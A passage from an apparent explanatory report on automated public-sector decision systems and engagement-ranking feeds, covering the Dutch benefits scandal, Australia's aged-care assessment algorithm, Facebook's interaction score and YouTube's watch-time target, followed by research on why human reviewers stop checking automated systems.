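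This mixture makes it hard to state an error rate comparable to Michigan's. The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, out of roughly 70,000 who applied, but that number covers everyone the authority treated unjustly, whether or not the model selected them. Amnesty also warned of a feedback loop like the one in the simulated Oakland patrols, with checks on parents in place of patrols. No independent measurements over time show that this happened to Dutch parents, so drift is possible here but unproven.

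Most of the people who exposed the scandal worked outside the authority. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, represented families from one childminding agency whose benefits the authority had stopped in 2014. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the families' treatment, and Sandra Palmen, an internal legal adviser, wrote a memo saying that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament kept asking for documents. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

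A change in the law can also make unchanged software wrong from a known date. In 2022, a change in Australian law gave officials more discretion over whether to suspend or cancel jobseekers' payments. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, nobody updated the largely automated system that applied the rules, and it followed the old ones for over two years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* notes that the department running the system had developed the legal change itself. The error began the day the new law took effect, so it was a failure to update rather than drift. Any check that compared the software's rules with the statute would have found it.

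### Australia's aged-care assessments

Two years after the Royal Commission reported, Australia put another automated system in charge of a large social programme. Since November 2025, people who want government-funded help to stay in their own homes have applied to Support at Home. An assessor interviews each applicant and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns a level of funding and another decides how urgently the person needs it. The eight ongoing levels are worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO), describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, which means it applies fixed rules to the answers and does not change unless somebody changes it.

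Assessors cannot override either result. Earlier guidance had let them, but by 1 November 2025 new manuals told them not to, with limited exceptions such as moving someone to end-of-life care (HelloCare, 2025). Officials told a Senate inquiry that the government had made this decision before the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. A person is still legally responsible for the funding decision but has no power to change the result. Internal notes in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) explain that an official called an assessment delegate decides the funding level, but must use the method the rules prescribe.

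The department defends this by arguing that money is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. The argument has some force, because assessors differ in their judgement and an applicant's funding shouldn't depend on who visits. In February 2026 the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament that the algorithm did not replace assessors, since "it relies on assessors documenting their advice in the IAT first" (quoted in Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). But consistency means only that people with the same recorded answers get the same result, so if the questions leave out something that matters, the tool will miss it for every applicant.

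What the department has published makes it hard to tell whether the tool does so. Designers of such a tool would ideally assess many people, see what care they then need, and check whether that care keeps them well. The Hindustan Times article says there is no public evidence that anyone did this. Experts estimated how much support people would need given their answers, and the algorithm follows those estimates. The target is therefore a set of expert opinions about need, and nobody has yet compared those opinions with what happens to the people the algorithm classifies.

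The tool also combines 11 separate questionnaires, each with some error. If each put 5 percent of people in the wrong category, and the errors were unrelated, 43 percent would be in the wrong category on at least one. This figure is only an illustration, and many such errors would cancel out or make no difference to funding. An error of one level changes a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

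The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a 104-page report on the tool on 26 October 2026. He called the department's administration of the system unreasonable and said that "a reasonable person would, in my view, lack confidence" that it was fair and consistent (quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*). He added that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework ...".

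The report also resolves conflicting accounts of how the algorithm was tested. Senators had heard that nobody trialled it before it went into use, Aged Care Guide reported. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that it had used to adjust the algorithm. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) explains that, according to the Ombudsman, the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The public could easily have thought they covered the current version.

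Two of the failings repeat those of Robodebt. The Royal Commission had recommended that people affected by automated decisions get plain explanations, a way to seek review, and access to the rules and algorithms. It had also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The Ombudsman found that the department had met neither recommendation. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, 20 days before his report, and he could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the algorithm's results.

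The department also had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts with assessment companies or confirmed that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. This complicates the case for an override, which would give more power to some assessors whose qualifications had not been confirmed. But the tool relies on the same assessors for its inputs, so preventing overrides does not protect applicants from a poor assessment.

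The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results are clinically right or measure how often they are wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a case from the Ombudsman's report in which the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease learned that she would wait ten to eleven months for help. The case shows what a low priority can mean for someone seriously ill, but individual cases can't show how common such results are.

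Aged Care Guide counted 989 requests for review, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them. It confirmed the original decision in 92 cases and changed or cancelled it in 132, or 59 percent of the decisions it reconsidered. Most of the other finalised requests ended because applicants withdrew or the department found that they had no legal standing.

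The 59 percent rate comes only from people who were unhappy enough to complain, so it cannot be applied to everyone else. Reviews also rarely catch errors in people's favour, because few people complain that the government has given them too much. Requests may have risen partly because of publicity, or because assessors can no longer correct a result themselves. The Ombudsman criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to find faults.

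An override would have helped the people concerned and given the department better evidence. Without one, the records contain only the algorithm's results. If assessors could replace a result and had to give a reason, the department would see which kinds of applicant they most often moved up or down, and could examine the rules for those groups. The assessors' judgements would not be a fully independent measure of need, since they also fill in the tool. But a growing number of corrections for people with dementia, for example, would be an early sign of trouble.

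The department had earlier added a function that lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment, which could hide their disagreement with the tool. Critics called the function a workaround in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. It is useful for correcting mistaken entries, but an assessor who thinks the answers are right and the funding level is wrong can change only the answers. If some assessors do this to reach the level they think is fair, the records will wrongly show that they agreed with the tool's result, and the department will adjust later versions using answers that no longer describe the applicants. No published evidence shows that this happens, but it is the kind of pressure on an indicator that Campbell described.

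The Ombudsman made ten recommendations. The main one was to change the law to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and referred to a narrower procedure for complex cases. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) reported that the government had started a rapid review in June. In October the government announced a route for reviewing results in exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms. Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, acknowledged in a joint statement that the system "isn't always getting it right".

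In November 2026 a Senate committee went further than the government, calling for an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. This was in an interim report with 19 recommendations. Senators argued that the algorithms frequently understate need. The committee's Greens chair, Penny Allman-Payne, and the opposition's Anne Ruston both attacked the system, while Labor senators withheld comment until the final report, now due in November 2027. During the same debate Rebekha Sharkie, a Centre Alliance crossbencher, said that the government had spent A$1.4 billion less than budgeted in the past financial year. Rae blamed this on providers that could not expand quickly enough. If he is right, tighter classification did not cause the underspend, but limited funding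 is also a weaker reason for refusing to correct a result.

The Integrated Assessment Tool has been in use for about a year, and nobody has published an independent measurement of how well its funding levels match what people need. It is reasonable to suspect that the match was poor from the start, but there is not yet evidence of drift. The evidence does establish a failure of correction, because an assessor who sees a wrong result has no authority to change it. The independent review is due in the first half of 2027. If it follows a sample of applicants and compares their funding with the care they turn out to need, it will provide the first independent measurement of any gap between the two.

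## What happened when online platforms optimised engagement for years?

The software that chooses what people see on YouTube, Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) has run for well over a decade and, unlike Australia's aged-care algorithm, learns from users' behaviour every day. The companies want people to find the service worth coming back to, and they sell the advertisements users see there. Their proxy is engagement, meaning what users visibly do, such as clicking, watching, liking, commenting and sharing.

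### How a feed puts posts in order

Twitter's users wrote about 400 million posts a day, and each user read a few hundred at most. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a platform chooses what to show by removing clearly illegal material, selecting candidate posts for each user, and ranking them. Keeping users entertained is too general an aim to determine which post goes first, so the platform has to rank posts by something that software can predict.

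For every candidate, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that employees have chosen, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest total first. This example uses three weights from Facebook's 2018 point system and invented probabilities for one user:

| Action | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Political argument |
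|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 6% |
| Substantial comment | 30 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Total score | | 0.55 | 1.25 |

The political post ranks higher, though the user is four times as likely to like the photo. New data keep the probabilities up to date, but the weights stay the same until someone at the company changes them. Some of the new data come from behaviour that the ranking itself helped to produce, as with the simulated police patrols. As with the health algorithm, the order can still be wrong when the predictions are accurate.

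### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that attracted many views. In a blog post that August, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that this had rewarded videos people clicked on and then abandoned, such as those with suggestive thumbnails. Suggestions would now favour videos that increased the total time a viewer spent on the site, including on whatever they watched next. Search followed in October, as Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012) reported.

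YouTube said it preferred watch time because viewers watching more "signals to us that they're happier with the content" and brings creators more revenue. A few creators had already shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others had made theirs longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this might not work.

The post cited an immediate rise in watch time as evidence of success. But the system was built to raise watch time, so the rise does not show whether viewers were happier. Watch time kept growing by about 50 percent a year, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*.

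YouTube later added surveys that ask some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering there, wrote in 2021 that the company counts the time they spent watching as "valued" only if they give the video four or five. Most people never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given, and YouTube checks those predictions against answers it has kept out of the training data.

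This was a real revision of the target, because someone had asked whether watch time measured what the company assumed it did. The check on the predictions is narrower, since it only tests whether the model can predict a rating, and a viewer who enjoys every video may still regret spending the evening watching them. Once predicted ratings help decide what people see, they need an independent check. Without a comparison of watch time and ratings over the years, outsiders can't tell whether the gap between them grew before the company acted.

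### Facebook's score for meaningful interactions

Much more is known about Facebook because Frances Haugen, a former employee, copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to regulators and journalists in 2021. In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), especially between friends and family. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with each other, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

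In the *Wall Street Journal* report *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second reason in the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Employees feared that users would eventually leave, and a data scientist later wrote that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined".

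The new score gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment, message or reshare. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Emoji reactions counted for more than likes because choosing one took an extra step and seemed to show a stronger feeling (Nieman Lab, 2021). Staff put the first version together in just over a month, according to an internal note that CNN obtained. Facebook told CNN that a lot of research had gone into the score and that it had tested several versions before launch.

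The change worked by the company's own measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, users considered posts from close friends and relatives more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users said that their feeds had got worse.

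Publishers and politicians had learned which posts Facebook's ranking rewarded. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material now did best and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He cited a BuzzFeed post about things white people say, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the post or arguing about race. A Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 percent after the ranking change. Parties in Spain said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents but used what worked. These sources had an interest in the outcome (BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13 percent in early 2018), and Facebook's spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Still, publishers and parties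 in several countries described the same shift.

### Which weights Facebook changed

Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). An internal study from November 2019, quoted by Canal Meio, found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" were more common on political and health misinformation than on other posts about those subjects. Facebook eventually cut the weight of "angry" to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes each. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* attributes the decision to evidence that users disliked getting angry reactions, rather than to concern about misinformation.

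*How Facebook Fills the Feed* notes that reducing the weight limited the spread of such posts. But if all the reactions to the political post in the example above were angry and all those to the photo were "love", the political post would score 0.95 with the new emoji weights and the photo 0.43. The political post would still rank first because of its comments.

A larger correction concerned reshares. The ranking raised a post if the software predicted that people further down a chain of shares would also share it or comment on it. In tests, weakening this boost for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending it to other subjects. After meeting Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."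 Facebook would therefore judge the correction by its effect on the same score that Stepanov's team considered faulty. Under that rule the company could adopt only corrections that hardly lowered the score, and fixing a serious fault would probably lower it more than that.

Facebook went further after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It had been giving live video up to 600 times the weight of other posts, and it cut the maximum to 60 times. In August it announced wider tests of a feed that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

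### What came out in court

In February 2026, Zuckerberg testified in a Los Angeles court about time spent, which he had been willing to sacrifice in 2018. A 20-year-old woman known as Kaley had sued Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, claiming that they had designed their products to be addictive and had harmed her mental health as a child. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle (2026), in *Takeaways*, report Zuckerberg's testimony that Instagram used to have goals for time spent but now concentrates on "utility and value". Kaley's lawyer then showed a 2022 document listing "milestones" for average daily use, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg replied that these were results the company expected if it did good work, and that it used time spent to compare itself with competitors such as TikTok.

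If he is right, time was no longer a target but remained a proxy for success. The difference may matter little to a product team that knows its managers will look at the number. *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* (Clough, 2026) reports that the jury found both companies liable in March and awarded $6 million. The jury was deciding whether the products had harmed one person, so the verdict is weak evidence of whether engagement became a worse measure over time.

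### What users say they want

Outside researchers have to study a platform's ranking without access to the company's systems. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports one such study, done on Twitter in February 2023, when its software predicted ten kinds of engagement. The researchers recruited 806 American users, whose browsers recorded the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. For comparison, the researchers also collected what a chronological feed would have shown, the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each tweet came from.

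The table gives the ranked feed's difference from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the ranked feed also expressed more hostility towards the reader's opponents (+0.24) and left readers with a lower opinion of them (−0.17). Readers felt more of every emotion, including happiness. The researchers had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, since contented users should be more likely to return. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so for politics the proxy conflicted with what users said they wanted.

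Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Ranking by surveys might therefore please users but show them less from people they disagree with. However, each person's 20 or so tweets may have included few civil ones from opponents.

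*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 with the users' broader values, such as caring for others or respect for tradition. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15), and the mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

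Replies may explain part of this. People reply to posts they object to, and X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Users' replies matched their values poorly, although their likes and reposts matched well. However, the engagement data came from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs an experimental test.

### Whether changing the feed changes opinions

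Showing people angrier posts does not necessarily change what they believe. In a large experiment during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil language on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, so the engagement ranking was not worse in every respect. Their political knowledge and their views of issues and opposing parties did not change significantly.

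*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment in which 23,377 users saw about a third less content from sources that shared their politics. The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes chosen in advance. In a related experiment, reported in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), reducing content from repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70 percent also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

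The dispute over timing is about the comparison group, which saw Facebook's normal feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. These changes altered the normal feed in the middle of the experiment, but Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent from election day to early March.

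Guess and colleagues found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the normal feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent drop and affected only the normal feed, the difference without them would have been about 22 percent. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and their study periods only partly overlapped. The criticism mostly weakens the finding that Facebook's ranking protects people from misinformation. It also weakens the finding on attitudes, though less directly, by showing that the experiment compared the chronological feed with Facebook's normal feed while the emergency changes were in place.

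An experiment on X suggests another reason why switching off a feed's ranking may do little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, according to a blog post of the same title. Nature Asia notes that moving people the other way had little effect. According to a summary by the researcher Fabio Giglietto, the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the ranking was switched off. The ranked feed did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. X in 2023 was a different platform from Facebook in 2020, but the result makes it risky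 to infer from a switch-off experiment that a ranking never had any influence.

Also, none of these experiments changes what gets posted. If Facebook's score led a Polish party to attack its opponents more often, people with a chronological feed would read those attacks too, so comparing them with people who had the ranked feed would not reveal the effect.

### How much of this is drift

Facebook's score probably matched its goal poorly from the start, because it gave a substantial comment the same 30 points whether it was a congratulation or an insult. The gap between score and goal then seems to have widened as publishers and political parties learned to provoke comments. The surveys from the summer of 2018 and the Polish party's estimate both support this, but neither is a series of measurements over several years. The two studies of Twitter and X each measured a different thing at a single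 point in time, so they show a gap but not whether it grew. YouTube's original target may be a clearer case of drift, if creators gradually learned to attract clicks with misleading pictures, but the company published no figures on how the problem changed over time.

Unlike the officials behind Robodebt, both companies reviewed their targets. They usually acted when something threatened the business or its reputation, such as abandoned videos, falling comments or the attack on the Capitol. According to WSKG's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that the interests of users and the company coincide, since people who have a bad experience have no reason to keep coming back. Milli and colleagues cite some support for this. Experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers in ranking can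 help to keep users, and in an experiment on Twitter, moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce liking or sharing.

But a company notices this kind of harm only if the people harmed use the product less. Someone who dislikes their feed may stay because their friends are there, and voters who never use Facebook can't use it less when parties become more hostile there. The 2018 change was supposed to improve well-being, but the score counted interactions and later surveys asked about feed quality. Facebook had even less information about the tone of public debate, for which it relied largely on complaints from publishers and parties.

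Outsiders can fill these gaps only if they have data and know when a ranking changed. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 emergency changes are still not public. Bagchi and colleagues could estimate their combined effect because Meta had shared figures on which links people viewed, but by September 2024 Meta had not updated those figures for two years.

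## Why do people stop checking?

Most of the systems described so far had people checking them, including caseworkers, supervisors, auditors and examiners, yet outsiders found most of the faults. Part of the reason is that people pay less attention when a machine is nearly always right. Organisations can also make careful checking slow, burdensome or pointless for the people who are supposed to do it.

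### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British radar operators hunting submarines missed more signals the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by asking volunteers to watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter or more after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports, in a summary of later research, that people also get worse at detecting signals as the signals become rarer.

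In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured how the rarity of targets affects people's ability to find them, using a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did, partly because they gave up looking sooner.

Making a machine more accurate can make its supervisor worse at finding the errors that remain. Suppose a reviewer handles 60 cases a day. If the machine makes a mistake in one case in 200, she will come across a mistake every three or four days. If engineers reduce the rate to one in 5,000, she will come across one about every four months.

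Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less because it usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues, people flew a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. People caught 82 percent of the missed faults when the system's reliability kept changing, but 33 percent when it stayed the same. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them, so the lapses came mainly from how people divided their attention between tasks.

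The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected that looking less often at a reliable instrument may be sensible. Suppose a check costs $10 in staff time and catches any mistake, and a missed mistake costs $5,000. If one case in 200 contains a mistake, a check saves $25 on average and is worth doing, but if only one in 5,000 does, it saves $1 and is not. But the institution knows the error rate only because people have been checking. If they stop and the machine gets worse, nobody will have the figures to show that checking is worthwhile again.

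Frequent false alarms can also discourage checking. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes less responsive to high-risk warnings after responding to a certain number of them. Hospital staff call a similar problem alert fatigue.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result from this bias: errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information against it, and errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

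In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82 to 46 percent. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes these results.

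Training people to use AI doesn't reliably keep them checking its output. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. One group received sound advice on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors on three of them. The first group scored about 85 percent on average and the second about 73 percent.

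Both experiments included far more errors than a working system would normally make, and neither followed the doctors for long enough to show whether they came to rely on the advice more. Most research has the second limitation. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour as people kept using the algorithm.

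They propose to measure several effects separately, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose some doctors have used a diagnostic tool on every case for a year, and others have never used it:

| Doctors | Tool today | Correct diagnoses, % |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the tool | Off | 80 |
| Using it for the first time | On | 88 |
| Used it for a year | On | 82 |
| Used it for a year | Off | 76 |

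The immediate effect of the tool is a gain of 8 points. The habituation effect, which is the difference a year of use makes to doctors who have the tool, is a loss of 6 points. The global effect is the sum of the two, a gain of 2 points. The skilling effect, which is the difference past use makes when the tool is off, is a loss of 4 points.

A one-day experiment would show a gain of 8 points. A year-long trial that compared users with non-users would show a gain of 2. A trial that switched the tool on and off for the same doctors would show a gain of 6 by the end of the year (82 percent with the tool and 76 percent without it), because the doctors' unassisted work had got worse.

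### Losing the practice that checking needs

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why people who supervise a machine might lose the ability to do so. Its main subjects are industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave the operators whatever they couldn't automate, which is usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that people keep only by using them, and the situations the machine can't handle tend to be harder than average.

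If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or weighs more factors, the operator monitoring it can't check each step and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, quotes Bainbridge's conclusion that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

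Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned by running it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Supervision could therefore work well for years and then weaken as the first generation retired. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes skill decay as a vicious cycle, because people who lose their skills are less able to take over from the machine.

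Recent evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspicious areas on the doctor's screen, and the centres switched it on for some days and off for others. In the three months before its introduction, 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, the same doctors found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI.

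The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the doctors saw somewhat different patients. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest declines, as would happen if their earlier rates had been partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

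Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in a Norwegian trial. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers had removed it. The Norwegian figures count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only changes within each row are comparable:

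| Doctors | Before AI, % | AI period, with AI, % | AI period, without AI, % | After removal, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | – | 27.2 |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | – | 36.3 |

Neither Norwegian group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, they may have paid less attention when it was off rather than lost their skill. The difference could also arise because the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the tool, as they found no more polyps with it than without it. Another possible reason is that the Norwegian measure leaves out small polyps, which critics say make up most of the extra polyps such tools find.

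The distinction matters for oversight because attention can return as soon as a person is in charge again, but a lost skill takes practice to rebuild. Neither study tested Bainbridge's larger worry about people who learn the job with the machine and never do it alone.

The Polish results also show how a trial can overstate a tool's benefit. In the months after AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with it and 22.4 percent without it. Both rates are below the 28.4 percent from before AI arrived, a decline that a comparison of examinations with and without AI would miss.

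### When managers treat the measure as the goal

Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for treating a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied this in laboratory experiments where participants acted as managers and had an imperfect measure of a company's strategy. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), participants whose pay depended on a single measure were more likely to act as if it were the strategy itself. Paying them for several measures of the same goal reduced the effect. A 2013 study by the same researchers found less surrogation among participants who had helped choose the strategy.

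Their explanation is that people faced with a difficult question often answer an easier one without noticing. At a bank like Wells Fargo, a manager might replace "Are our customers loyal?" with "How many products does each household have?", which can be answered from the monthly report. A manager who doesn't notice the substitution has no reason to compare the two, so target review stops even if nobody decides to stop it.

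The 2013 result suggests one way surrogation could grow over time. The people who chose a measure usually remember what it left out, but they eventually leave, and their successors may know it only as the definition of success. This is an inference, because the experiments did not follow an organisation through years of staff turnover. Surrogation also affects some people more than others. At Facebook, some employees saw that the interaction score was faulty, but a proposed correction still had to avoid lowering the score much.

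### How exceptions become routine

People may also notice a warning and gradually get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Rubber O-rings sealed the joint, and its designers had expected them to stay undamaged. After a flight in 1981, engineers found a damaged ring. They investigated, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and accepted the damage as a tolerable risk. When they found worse damage after later flights, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted.

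Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She found that staff had largely followed NASA's procedures and recorded their reasons at each step, whereas earlier accounts had blamed managers for knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule. The same process could hide a widening gap in a metric. In the invented housing department, the gap never grew by more than 6 points in one year, so managers who compared each gap only with the previous year's might never have been alarmed.

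The organisational scholar Scott Snook used the term practical drift for a slow separation between written procedures and what people do. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines an accident on 14 April 1994, when two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Written orders required fighters to sweep the area before other aircraft entered, and every aircraft to change its identification code at the Iraqi border. Helicopter crews had long entered before the sweep and kept the same code after crossing the border, without anything going wrong. The fighter pilots expected other aircraft to follow the orders.

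In Snook's account, each group's habits suited its own work, and the danger appeared only when groups relying on different versions of the rules interacted. An office that reviews automated decisions could develop the same problem. Suppose a rule requires reviewers to read the whole file, but under pressure they start reading only the summary. Auditors who still believe that somebody reads every file will then trust the reviewers' approval too much.

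### Cost, volume and authority

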